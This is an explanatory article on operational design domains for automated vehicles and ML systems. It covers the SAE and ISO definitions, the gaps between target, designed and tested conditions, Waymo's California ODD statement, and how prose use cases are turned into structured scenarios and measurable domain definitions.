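# Operational design domains and use-case narratives in the safety testing of machine learning

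## What an operational design domain is

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The term comes from automated driving. A driverless shuttle bus, for instance, might have an ODD of town roads with a 25 mph limit, in daylight, with a dry surface and clear air. The manufacturer's claim that the shuttle can drive safely by itself covers only those conditions. In any others, the shuttle should stop, hand over to a person or stay in the depot.

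Suppose a town buys this shuttle to run between its railway station and its hospital, and the town lies in a river valley with fog on many autumn mornings. The town has a safety problem, even though the shuttle has no defect and the manufacturer did not lie. The town's staff could find the problem before anyone boards by comparing the conditions the shuttle suits with the conditions in the town, provided that somebody wrote both down.

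### The SAE and ISO definitions

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, is the usual reference. It defines an operational design domain as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include, among other things, limits on weather and other surroundings, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts by day from a fenced-off seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route.

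An ODD belongs to a feature, so a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature has an ODD for each. Each feature has only one ODD, however many conditions it includes, because the feature works as designed only when all of them are met at once. A dry road at midnight and a wet road at noon are both outside the shuttle's ODD because each fails one condition.

The automation level alone therefore describes a feature poorly. SAE International points out that airport people movers have run at Level 4 (no human fallback needed within the ODD) for decades, because they follow an enclosed course with almost nothing on it. A Level 3 feature, which still relies on a person ready to take over, can be much harder to build if it has to handle open roads and bad weather. Only Level 5 has no ODD limits. A manufacturer may set these limits for technical reasons, but also for revenue or risk management.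 So when the town's buyers see that the ODD excludes fog, they can't tell from that alone whether the shuttle drives badly in fog or the company chose not to offer service in fog.

The international standard on the subject is ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). It defines the ODD much as J3016 does, as the specific static and dynamic conditions within which an automated driving system is designed to function. It mainly adds a shared vocabulary of ODD attributes and rules for writing them down. Each attribute is a single property of the conditions, such as rainfall or road type, and has a set of permitted values.

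### Where the term came from

The first version of SAE International's J3016, from January 2014, used the phrase "driving mode" instead. A driving mode was a type of vehicle operation, such as merging onto an expressway or crawling through a traffic jam. The September 2016 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), made ODD the preferred term for many of the old uses but kept driving modes as one possible ingredient. By 2021 the committee advised against using "driving mode" for the ODD because it considered the term imprecise and thought it left out many of the relevant conditions. For example, "low-speed town driving" describes the shuttle's work in both fog and sunshine.

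The US road safety agency, NHTSA, adopted the term in the same month, September 2016. In its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*, it asked manufacturers to document an ODD for each system, covering at least road types, geographic area, speed range and environmental conditions, and to put a plain-language summary in the owner's manual. The policy was guidance and used "should" throughout.

Ten years later the idea is part of international regulation. A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules rest on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The draft technical regulation required manufacturers to describe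 the ODD, according to the law firm Sidley's analysis *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026). How they should describe it is not yet settled. A working-group paper on GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* page lists an "ODD description taxonomy" among the items that the original versions did not address. Two manufacturers can therefore both comply with descriptions that a town council would struggle to compare.

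The J3016 wording may change. ISO publishes a technically equivalent document, and *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, shows a revision that began in August 2023.

### Target domain and current domain

The town's fog belongs to a different set of conditions, the target operational domain (TOD). BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines it as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during its deployment. Unlike the ODD, which specifies a product, the TOD describes a place, so it would be the same whichever company's shuttle the town bought.

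ISO is not quite consistent about how the ODD and TOD should relate. It writes that the TOD is often larger than the ODD, but a few lines later that the ODD of any system working in a TOD should be expected to contain the whole TOD. The second passage is probably the requirement, and the first a description of what usually happens. ISO also acknowledges that no practical ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in a TOD. Where the TOD is larger, ISO calls for risk mitigation, which for the town could mean keeping a driver on board from October to March or cancelling the service on foggy mornings.

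In practice, even ISO uses the labels inconsistently. Its text describes a city council writing an "ODD definition" as part of a procurement specification. By ISO's other definitions, a document like that describes a target domain, because it sets out what the town needs and no engineer has designed anything to meet those needs yet.

The current operational domain (COD) is the set of conditions immediately around the vehicle at a given moment, so it is narrower than either. If fog forms while the shuttle is halfway to the hospital, the COD no longer matches the ODD, which engineers call an ODD exit. In its 2016 policy, NHTSA asked that a vehicle in this position move to a minimal risk condition (parked at the roadside, for example) and alert its occupants that it was doing so.

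It is not always clear when a system has left its ODD, though. SAE International gives the example of a Level 3 motorway feature whose ODD requires visible lane lines. When the lines disappear for a short stretch, the feature carries on using a digital map and the vehicle ahead. When they later disappear for longer, it prompts the human to take over. On this account, a brief change need not count as an exit, and the driving system determines when fallback is necessary. This is sensible for driving but awkward for testers, because two systems with the same written ODD may leave it at different moments.

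Under guidance from the University of York, a developer who has defined an ODD must show that the vehicle operates safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. The shuttle must therefore be designed to recognise fog, even though it was not designed to drive in it.

### Use cases and scenarios

A use-case narrative is a prose account of what a system does, for whom, where and under what circumstances. The town's might read: "The shuttle takes outpatients, many of them frail, from the station to the hospital every fifteen minutes, starting at seven so that they arrive before the clinics open." Much of this doesn't belong in an ODD, which covers operating conditions but not why people travel or what happens to them if the service stops. But a narrative often implies conditions that the ODD omits. The town's narrative doesn't mention darkness,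 but it is dark at seven in December, and the shuttle's ODD covers only daylight.

A scenario is a sequence of events within given conditions, including what other people and vehicles do. If a shuttle's ODD includes dry town roads in daylight, one scenario within it is a child running out from behind a parked van while a cyclist overtakes the shuttle. ISO treats the two concepts as distinct but related, with the ODD supplying the operating conditions and a scenario adding events, triggers and changing behaviour. One ODD can therefore contain any number of scenarios, and the same kind of scenario can occur in different conditions. ISO gives the example of a blind-spot detection test, which engineers could set on a motorway or a city-centre street. Testers can also use the ODD to sort scenarios into those inside it, outside it and on its boundary.

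### Why machine learning needs a stated domain

Engineers stated the limits of their products long before machine learning (ML), which fits a program's behaviour to examples instead of having programmers write it out. More depends on those stated limits when a product uses ML.

The shuttle's door controller follows a rule, written by a programmer, that keeps the doors shut while the wheels turn. A reviewer can read the rule and work out when it holds. The pedestrian detector contains no such rule, because nobody knows how to describe what a pedestrian looks like in terms of pixel values. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same difficulty with a car in an image. Developers instead collect labelled pictures, and a training procedure finds a function that fits them. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine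 Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) describe this as inferring the intended behaviour from data, rather than specifying and programming it as engineers once did.

The data therefore stand in for much of the specification, and they always have gaps because nobody can collect every possible input. The National Academies committee explains that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between training examples should get a response between theirs. A foggy street doesn't fall between two clear ones, so the assumption doesn't cover it. Nobody can tell which gaps matter without a stated domain.

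Developers usually gather one pool of data and split it into a training part and a test part. The two parts resemble each other, so the test score looks good, and it is easy to miss that their resemblance to real operation is only an assumption. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, propose using the test data as the requirements specification instead. Their example assumes an environment of 40% fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights, and sets a required performance for each. The model must correctly classify 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles on fine days, and 85% of both on fine nights. These figures are low and only illustrative, but the format is useful because a developer can't fill it in without first deciding what conditions the system is for.

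A model's overall test score is the sum of *p* × *r* over all conditions, where *p* is the share of test cases from a condition and *r* is the model's success rate in that condition. Suppose the shuttle's detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear air and 80% in fog (invented numbers). On a test set with 5% fog, it scores 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 80%, or about 98%. If 30% of the pedestrians it meets in the town are in fog, it finds about 93% overall and misses more than three times as many people as the test score suggested. The manufacturer's ODD excludes fog, so 99% is the right figure for the manufacturer, but it doesn't tell the town how well the detector works in fog.

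An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution, which is different from being outside the ODD. People write an ODD in words like "daylight" and "dry", but the model receives pixels, and very different images can fit the same words. The National Academies report stresses that systems in open environments will encounter novel objects even inside their domain. For example, someone crossing a dry, sunny street in a dinosaur costume is inside the shuttle's ODD but probably unlike anything in its training set. The reverse can also happen, since light drizzle is outside the ODD but may barely change the image.

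### Five kinds of gap

In what follows, T is the target domain, O is the ODD, D is the conditions the test data cover, and C is the current conditions. With these symbols, it is fairly easy to name the ways a system and its surroundings can fail to match.

| Gap | In letters | For the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Needed but not designed for | T outside O | The town has fog, and the ODD excludes it |
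| Claimed but untested | O outside D | The ODD includes roundabouts, and no test did |
| Irrelevant data | D outside O | Half the test images come from motorways |
| ODD exit | C outside O | Fog forms while passengers are on board |
| Failure in claimed and tested conditions | C inside both O and D | The shuttle misses a pedestrian at noon on a dry road |

Kaakai and colleagues give an aviation example in which two of these gaps appear on the same chart. A hypothetical ML component for take-off is specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four-tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so if the operator flies cargo, the component faces conditions it needs to handle but wasn't designed for. The designers then need to correct the requirement, perhaps to Mach 0.5. The example also supposes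 that there is too little take-off data to train on for the specified altitudes below sea level. The designers respond by restricting the model itself to sea level and above, which leaves the rest of the component to handle lower altitudes.

Irrelevant data do less harm, but they cost money and can inflate a score if the extra conditions are easy. Some tests outside the ODD are still useful, and ISO considers them important for guarding against use in situations the system was not designed for. Test runs in fog can show whether the shuttle refuses to start, though they don't show how well it drives in clear air.

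An ODD exit differs from a target domain that is too large mainly in when people can discover it. The town can compare T with O before signing a contract, but an exit, when C falls outside O, happens in service. If T lay entirely inside O and had been described correctly, exits would not occur, so a surprising exit is also evidence that the description of the town was wrong. Exits can also be hard to notice. The National Academies report warns that a domain detector that relies on an ML component inherits that component's errors.

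Better description of the operating conditions helps least when a system fails in conditions that were both claimed and tested, because the description was already adequate. The National Academies report lists several causes of such failures: models make more mistakes on less common cases, human annotators mislabel images, and models can learn coincidental patterns during training. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

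Even here, the diagnosis depends on which attributes the ODD lists. Suppose the shuttle fails to detect pedestrians when the sun is low and straight ahead. If the ODD lists only "dry" and "daylight", this is a failure in tested conditions. If it also lists sun angle, and every test took place around midday, the same failure is in untested conditions. Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for a related category of data, which falls inside the ODD as written but would fall outside a correct description with at least one more parameter.

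The letters also show only whether a condition is present in the data, not how often it occurs. Completeness is the extent to which a dataset contains every kind of condition in the ODD, and representativeness is the extent to which conditions occur as often in the dataset as they do in operation. The National Academies report describes medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital and then moved to one with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Even if the original data included every type of patient, leaving no gap in the table above, error rates would still rise as the rare cases became common.

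### Counterparts in other sectors

Other industries have concepts similar to the ODD, under older names. An aircraft's flight envelope specifies the combinations of altitude and speed at which it must operate properly. A concept of operations describes how people will use a system and in what setting, from the users' point of view. A medical device's intended use is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for and which patients and users it is meant for.

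In each sector, someone writes a narrative of the use, and engineers turn it into a domain with measurable attributes. They use the domain to set acceptance criteria (the measurable conditions that data or test results must meet to pass), decide what data to collect and choose test cases. If the town's narrative never mentions fog, the engineers have no reason to collect foggy images. Evidence from the field later shows where the earlier steps went wrong.

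## How use cases are described in prose, and what the prose leaves out

A fuller version of the town's narrative might read:

> The shuttle takes outpatients from the station to the hospital so that they don't need a taxi or a lift from relatives. Many are frail, and some travel alone. It runs every fifteen minutes from seven in the morning until the last clinic closes. At each stop it waits until everyone has sat down. If the road is blocked or a passenger falls ill, the shuttle pulls over somewhere safe, and someone in the control room talks to the passengers and sends help.

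This contains a purpose (sparing patients a taxi), a place, the users, a normal course of events, two exceptions (a blocked road and a sick passenger) and a fallback for when the normal course breaks down. It still leaves a lot out. "Somewhere safe" does not specify a location, and the fallback assumes a working mobile signal along the whole route, which a river valley may not have.

Some omissions are deliberate. Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) explain in *Setting AI in context* that writers of use cases try to convey how a system reacts to different situations in as little text as possible. A requirements engineer then translates the text into requirements. Every use case assumes a context, and the requirements hold only in that context, so a writer who shortens the text may leave out conditions that the requirements depend on.

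The writer might be a buyer, such as the town, or a product manager at the manufacturer. The readers are more varied. *Scenario Description Language (SDL)*, a manual from the research group WMG at the University of Warwick, lists what different people want from descriptions of driving situations. Developers want a common structure so that they can share and reuse the descriptions. Test engineers want enough detail to run a test without guessing. Regulators want descriptions that a non-specialist can follow, and the public wants a general idea of what the testers tried. WMG acknowledges that some of these wishes compete.

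### Waymo's California statement, line by line

Waymo runs robotaxis in California and must describe its ODD to the state. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* does this in about two pages of text, plus maps. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current version on 21 November 2025. That version still defined the approved domain in August 2026, when the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the passenger service, cleared Waymo's latest expansion.

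The entry on road types includes "all roadway types and areas accessible for ride-hailing and goods delivery services". Waymo then uses "such as" to introduce freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, "other roadways", parking lots and driveways. A tester can try the car on any of the named types, but they are only examples, so the list is open-ended. The phrase "accessible for ride-hailing" defines the domain by Waymo's business, so a road seems to count if Waymo can pick someone up there.

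Waymo's "Speed Range" entry includes all speed limits but gives no top speed for the car. A test team could cover every limit posted in the service area, but the entry doesn't specify how fast the car will go or what it should do when everyone around it is driving 15 mph over the limit.

The weather entry has the only explicit exclusion. Waymo includes all rain, fog and "other conditions", but does not "at this time" allow driverless operation when there is "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway". A county under snow is clearly outside the ODD and a single icy bridge is probably inside it, but Waymo does not say how deep the snow or ice must be, how much of the road surface it must cover, or over what area to measure it. Falling snow that melts on contact appears to be inside the ODD, and so does wildfire smoke, presumably as one of the "other conditions". The claim to handle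 "all rain" is clear, unlike "widespread", and one failure in a cloudburst would count against it, but no finite number of tests could establish it.

Waymo adds that its system tends to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier. Strictly speaking, this describes behaviour and doesn't belong in an ODD, but it is one of the more testable sentences in the document. A tester could plot the car's speed against visibility to check whether it slows as visibility drops, though Waymo doesn't say how much it should slow. Waymo's stated reason is that slowing down helps the car respond to the surrounding traffic, which usually slows down too, and it doesn't mention sensor range.

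A claim that a system works at "all times of day and night" cannot be checked just by testing it at each hour, because the light can vary widely at the same hour. At eight in the evening, the cameras might face a low sun, a well-lit shopping street or a rural road with no lamps.

Under "Dynamic Operating Parameters", Waymo reserves the right to change the operating parameters for some or all of its cars at various times, for example by restricting service at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather. The other entries therefore describe only an outer limit, and the domain in force within it can differ between cars and between hours. If a car meets conditions outside the parameters that apply to it, Waymo writes, the system "is designed to be capable of achieving a minimal risk condition". A tester could create such conditions and watch what the car does, but only after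 finding out which parameters were in force. Even then, the wording sets no limit on how long the car may take to stop or where it may do so.

The map is the most testable part, because any address is either inside the boundary or outside it. The text beside it is much harder to test. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments" and promises a "thorough validation process" before it drives without a human in a new area, but gives no criteria for either.

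Several conditions never appear by name:

- roadworks, flooded streets and railway crossings
- traffic lights that have lost power, and police officers directing traffic by hand
- loss of the mobile network
- dirty or damaged sensors (one set of words covers two vehicle models, the Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai)

The literal meaning of "all" covers nearly everything on this list. A reader can't tell whether Waymo tested these conditions, considered them briefly or never thought of them.

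The ODD statement has no entry for operational disruptions. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC)'s *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records a protest by San Diego's public transit operator that Waymo cars could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks. The operator gave the San Francisco power outage of December 2025 as an example. CPUC staff ruled that this was not a proper ground for protest, because they were reviewing only Waymo's passenger safety plan and the DMV is responsible for safe operation on the road. Yet the same staff evidently thought the subject mattered, since they had asked Waymo in May for more information on how it protects riders during operational disruptions.

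In Waymo's defence, a broad ODD is a demanding claim. If one of its cars fails in heavy rain, the company can't reply that the car wasn't designed for it. The statement also isn't a test plan, and the DMV can ask for other evidence. But a reader who has only the statement, such as a transit operator or a town considering the service, learns very little about when the cars should stop, even though it lists where they may go.

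The statement also contains almost nothing about people, apart from a few lines on Waymo's trained drivers. The California Public Utilities Commission requires companies to cover passengers in a separate document, the passenger safety plan. It must describe how passengers find the right car, how they reach staff during the ride, what happens if someone hostile approaches, and how all of this works for people with limited mobility or impaired vision. This division makes sense because the two agencies have different expertise, but some situations belong in both documents. If a car carrying a blind passenger stops on the shoulder of an unlit freeway, the operating conditions and the passenger's need for support are both problems, and each makes the other worse.

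### What the law asks for

Waymo's headings closely follow California's definition of an ODD. The state defines it as the specific domain or domains in which an automated function or system "is designed to properly operate", and lists geographic area, roadway type, speed range, environmental conditions such as weather and daylight, and "other domain constraints". Apart from geographic area, the wording nearly matches a 2016 US Department of Transportation definition, which DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, quotes in its work on describing ODDs. A company that fills in one entry per listed item has plausibly complied. The definition doesn't list roadworks or power cuts separately, which may be why Waymo's statement has no headings for them.

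The definition matters more when a manufacturer wants to change its operations. To expand its geographic area, the manufacturer must submit an amended application and get the DMV's approval before it starts operating in the new area. But Waymo describes changing the unpublished working parameters within the approved limits as part of its daily operations.

When California revised its rules in 2026, the DMV moved away from detailed lists, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It had proposed that manufacturers of heavy trucks submit every specific route and local road in the ODD, but dropped this after commenters objected that the lists would be burdensome to maintain as operations grew. Instead the department will rely on a "comprehensive description" of the manufacturer's safety case, on monthly or quarterly data, and on its power to request information about incidents. It kept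 one domain limit of its own, which bars heavy trucks from local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a "direct route" between places such as depots and distribution centres. The DMV describes a direct route as one that is linear, "geographically logical" and efficient. People could interpret these terms differently, which suggests that regulators find it as hard as manufacturers do to define a boundary precisely.

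The UN rules of June 2026 consist of two instruments. The first is a regulation under a 1958 agreement, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The second is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of it into national law.

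Neither instrument works mainly through fixed tests. In a session report reproduced with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the co-chair of the drafting group explains that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. That makes the manufacturer's description of the domain more important. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph of the regulation requiring test plans to explain how the chosen scenarios give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries". Foretellix sells tools for measuring coverage and has an interest in a strict reading, but even the quoted words alone would be hard to meet with a statement like Waymo's. That statement gives only two boundaries that a tester could approach, the edge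 of the map and the onset of widespread snow or ice, and only the map edge has a definite position.

The UN drafters chose not to sort systems by use, and Siddartha Khastgir of WMG calls their regulation "use-case agnostic" in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). EU vehicle law does sort them by use. In its 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Commission reasoned that the assessment relies heavily on traffic scenarios relevant to each use case, so the law had to define the use cases and officials should review them regularly. One of them is automated valet parking, which the Commission redefined in a 2026 amendment as a parking feature working within an ODD. When a use case is named, the assessor knows at once which scenarios to look for, but a new kind of service may have to wait until the law names it.

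The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses a related term, "intended purpose", for the use that the provider intends for an AI system, including the specific context and conditions of use, as set out in its instructions, technical documentation and promotional material. A brochure that promises rides "in any weather" is therefore part of the description. The Act leaves most requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law, so the term has more direct effect in fields such as medical devices. As passed, the Act applied its main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026, and from August 2027 where the AI is part of a product already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so a developer should check the consolidated text before planning around them.

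### How engineering teams understand the context

These rules all assume that the people building the system understand the description. Heyn and colleagues tested that assumption by interviewing 13 people who work on automated driving. Seven came from suppliers in Sweden and the United States, four from car manufacturers in Sweden, China and Japan, one from a Japanese research company and one from the Swedish Transport Administration. The researchers chose them for variety, and the group included function developers, system engineers, safety managers and a product owner. Each interview lasted about an hour. The researchers sorted the statements into themes, presented these to a focus group of four interviewees, and reported those that a simple majority endorsed.

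None of the 13 participants was entirely sure what "context definition" meant in automated driving. Two thought it was the same as the operational design domain (ODD), while most saw the ODD as a representation of the context. Everyone accepted the SAE definition of the ODD, but most called it incomplete. They wanted it to include the state of the vehicle, especially what its sensors can do, and the behaviour of the driver. They asked, for example, whether the system can operate with a drunk or distracted person at the wheel. Ten wanted road and lane conditions spelled out.

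The interviewees disagreed on whether the use case or the ODD comes first. One starts with the use case, explores where it would happen, and derives the ODD from the findings. Another starts with an initial ODD, keeps the use cases that fit it, and adjusts both "back and forth" as the team learns what the system can do. Either order can work, but if a manufacturer follows one and its supplier the other, each could be waiting for a document that the other expects to receive.

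The clearest example of ambiguity in the study is the phrase "in good weather conditions". The participants had no agreed terms for properties that aren't expressed as numbers, so they couldn't compare what one team meant by good weather with what another team meant. Heyn and colleagues point out that developers often limit a machine learning model to a context implicitly, through their choice of training and validation data. If nobody defines good weather, the phrase ends up meaning whatever the weather was when the data was collected.

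Interviewees also complained that people don't mark which statements are assumptions. A developer who reads that a vehicle responds linearly to some input may not know whether an engineer measured this or guessed it. Function developers, who write the software, often have no part in defining the context and no direct contact with the person who did. If they discover during development that the context has changed, they often have no way to report it back. This can make the system unsafe. Interviewees also described teams that don't know the real context and so start with an ODD that is too strict and widen it slowly, which takes time and can leave the product overly cautious.

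The study's thirteen interviews, most of them at a single supplier, can't show how common these problems are. The focus group consisted of people who had already raised the complaints, so its agreement is weak confirmation. The study also predates ISO 34503, which now supplies much of the shared vocabulary that every participant asked for. A shared vocabulary helps clarify terms like "good weather", but it helps much less when assumptions are unlabelled or developers are left out of meetings.

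### Two forms between prose and code

Structured prose is one response to this. The writer still uses readable sentences, but has to fit them to a pattern, and the pattern makes some omissions visible. Take this passage from the town's narrative:

> Near the hospital entrance, patients often cross in front of the shuttle, and some walk very slowly. The shuttle waits for them, even when it is running late.

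BSI Flex 1889 sets out a structured natural language for test scenarios at Level 3 and above. BSI intends it to let regulators, approval authorities and safety engineers who don't write code use the same language as developers. WMG's related language builds a description from an actor, an activity, a location, an event and the ambient conditions. An invented example on that pattern, not taken from the BSI text, would be:

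> In daylight with no rain, pedestrian P1 is slowly crossing the two-lane road beside the hospital stop from left to right as the shuttle approaches.

The original passage didn't mention the light or the weather, but here the writer has to specify them. "Slowly" is still vague, which WMG allows at its most readable level. At the more detailed level, the engineer replaces the word with a range of speeds, and for an individual test, with a single speed.

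In *Writing Accessible and Correct Test Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, Bruto da Costa, Irvine and colleagues justify separate levels on the grounds that readability trades off against expressiveness, and that a regulator shouldn't have to learn a programming syntax to judge a safety case. They also built a tool that checks scenarios at both levels. If a scenario refers to a road it never introduced, the tool reports that the road is not defined. Software can't reliably catch this omission in ordinary prose, and human readers miss it because they imagine a road for themselves.

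Software can also translate a detailed scenario into readable text. Safety Pool's *Generate flex1889* describes a button in an online scenario database that produces BSI Flex 1889 text from a stored scenario. This should keep the two versions consistent, but the text probably can't include a purpose that nobody stored. A well-formed description also doesn't make a system safe, and BSI (2023) excludes from its scope the processes for assessing or approving a system as safe.

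Autoware, an open-source project for self-driving software, uses a format from ordinary software testing called Gherkin. Under the rules in the Autoware Foundation's *Use Cases*, "Given" introduces the initial scene, "When" introduces what the surroundings do, and "Then" introduces how the vehicle under test, always called Ego, responds. A feature description explains why the test exists, and a scenario description explains what it tests. The hospital passage might become:

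```
Feature: Waiting for patients near the hospital
  Many patients walk slowly and need time to cross.

Scenario: Pedestrian crosses ahead of Ego
  A slow pedestrian crosses as Ego approaches the stop.

  Given Ego drives toward the hospital stop on a two-lane road
  And the weather is dry and the time is midday
  And Pedestrian0 stands at the kerb, dx_pedestrian0_ego ahead of Ego
  When Pedestrian0 crosses the road at speed vy_pedestrian0
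  Then Ego stops before Pedestrian0
  When Pedestrian0 reaches the far kerb
  Then Ego continues driving to the hospital stop
  And Ego drives with no collisions at all times
```

The two odd-looking names are parameters for the pedestrian's distance from Ego and speed across the road. Engineers fill in the values later. Autoware's naming rules are strict enough that a reader can decode the names, in which *d* means distance, *v* velocity, *x* the direction along the road and *y* the direction across it.

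The important difference from the earlier version is that Autoware's has "Then" lines, which state what the vehicle should do. WMG's sentence only sets up the situation, because its language leaves out detailed behaviour for the vehicle under test, which the vehicle's own software determines. Autoware's lines are still imprecise, since "stops before Pedestrian0" could mean five metres or five centimetres away. The Autoware Foundation also keeps timing loose on purpose, distinguishing only between events that happen one after another and events that overlap.

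One of its rules almost directly addresses the complaint about hidden assumptions. Writers may not omit information from lines that begin with "And" or "But", even if the previous line implies it. This makes the text repetitive, but the repetition is useful because people often leave out what seemed too obvious to write down.

### What ordinary prose does better

Both rewrites omit the hospital passage's statement that the shuttle waits "even when it is running late". From this, engineers can learn that waiting takes priority over punctuality when the two conflict. A tester could add a line putting Ego five minutes behind schedule, but would only think of it after reading the prose.

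Waymo's statement uses a similar phrase when it says that trained drivers may take over at any time, and that Waymo trains them to do so for safety, for compliance with traffic law or for "community values". Nobody could write a pass mark for community values, but drivers can learn from the phrase something that a list of road types and rainfall rates has no place for. A manoeuvre can be legal and safe and still be a reason to take the wheel, for instance when the car is about to stop across the entrance to a funeral.

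Readers can also infer unlisted conditions from a stated purpose, just as they could infer darkness from the seven o'clock start. An engineer who reads that the shuttle serves a hospital will probably think of sirens, walking frames, wheelchairs and relatives who stop in the bus bay to drop someone off. Autoware's feature description includes a line or two about purpose next to the test, which is good practice but depends on someone having written the purpose down.

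Turning a written scenario into code still requires the writer and the engineers to talk to each other. ASAM's *Workflows for stakeholders*, part of the documentation for a widely used scenario language, describes a process in which someone without technical knowledge writes a scenario in everyday words and passes it to engineers, who turn it into code. This lets a nurse or a bus driver contribute, but Heyn and colleagues' interviewees complained about this kind of handover, where the writer never meets the person who implements the text. A sensible town would have the hospital's transport staff read the coded scenarios back in plain language and point out what had changed.

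Prose is also the natural place to describe what people do when the automation stops. In the town's narrative, someone in the control room talks to the passengers and sends help. A reader can ask how many shuttles that person watches. If it is six, and fog in the valley stops them all at once, five groups of outpatients will be waiting for a call.

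## From prose to a measurable domain definition

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer advertises an improved model for "urban roads by day in light rain". The town wants to know whether that covers its route on a particular wet afternoon, and a test engineer wants to know whether it covers a particular test. The phrase is too vague to answer either question, so somebody has to turn it into a definition precise enough that everyone who applies it reaches the same yes-or-no answer.

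To make the definition measurable, an engineer lists the conditions that the phrase and the narrative imply, places each in a taxonomy (a standard tree of categories), and gives each a unit and a boundary. The engineer then writes rules that include some conditions, exclude others and make some depend on others, and checks for contradictions. The engineer will probably repeat these steps, because the later ones tend to expose conditions missing from the list.

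### Listing and sorting the conditions

"Urban roads" implies junctions, crossings, buses, cyclists, parked vans and, eventually, a coned-off lane. "Light rain" implies a wet road, puddles, spray and a grey sky. The town's narrative adds a mobile signal for the control room.

ISO sorts conditions like these into three branches. Scenery elements, such as roads, junctions, signs and bridges, have a fixed position. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are those that can move, namely the traffic and the vehicle itself. Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, had already used the same branches in a UK specification and quantified many of the attributes.

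Some placements are surprising. A bridge that opens for boats is scenery, because its location never changes even though its state does. A parked van is a dynamic element, since Khastgir counts stationary vehicles as traffic. Rain is an environmental condition, but the wet road it leaves is scenery, under the surface of the drivable area. "Light rain" therefore needs an entry in each branch, and it is easy to miss one.

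ISO's road types include motorways, primary roads, distributor roads and minor roads, but not "urban" roads. ISO lets authors add an attribute to the taxonomy if they put it in the right place and justify it, and it requires them to define whichever road types they use. The engineer might translate "urban roads" as distributor and minor roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. This changes the claim, because it excludes a 40 mph dual carriageway through the town centre, which most people would call urban.

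### Units and boundaries

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* treats each attribute as a variable with a data type. In the example that *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) develops, road type takes one of three named values, the presence of pedestrians is true or false, and speed is a real number. Any particular time and place gives each attribute one value. If the attributes are A₁ to Aₙ, with sets of possible values D₁ to Dₙ, an ODD is then a function

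f : D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ → {inside, outside}.

The automotive standards association ASAM uses the same idea in the concept paper for its ODD format, and asks that every situation, including uncertain ones, be classified as either inside or outside the ODD.

ISO requires the author to supply an objective measurement for every attribute, so a term like "fairly light" is not enough. For rain, Khastgir suggests bands in millimetres per hour. Light rain is below 2.5, moderate rain goes up to 7.6, heavy up to 50 and violent up to 100, and anything more is a cloudburst. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of ambient light and night means less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient lighting" in between.

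Thresholds vary between sources. An example in ASAM's concept paper defines light rain as less than 5 mm/h with droplets under 1 mm across, so 4 mm/h rain with such droplets is light by that definition but moderate by Khastgir's. Another example in the same paper defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with droplets over 1 mm. A domain definition that combined the two would have a gap, because rain falling at 6 mm/h in droplets under 1 mm is neither light nor heavy.

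A rainfall rate also needs a period and an area over which it is averaged. Khastgir points out that rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, and requires authors to state both the period and the area. A one-minute average from a rain gauge at the hospital and an average over a radar pixel covering half the valley could put the same street on different sides of the 2.5 mm/h threshold. The boundary can also include a duration, as in ISO's example of a system whose ODD allows up to two minutes of heavy rain.

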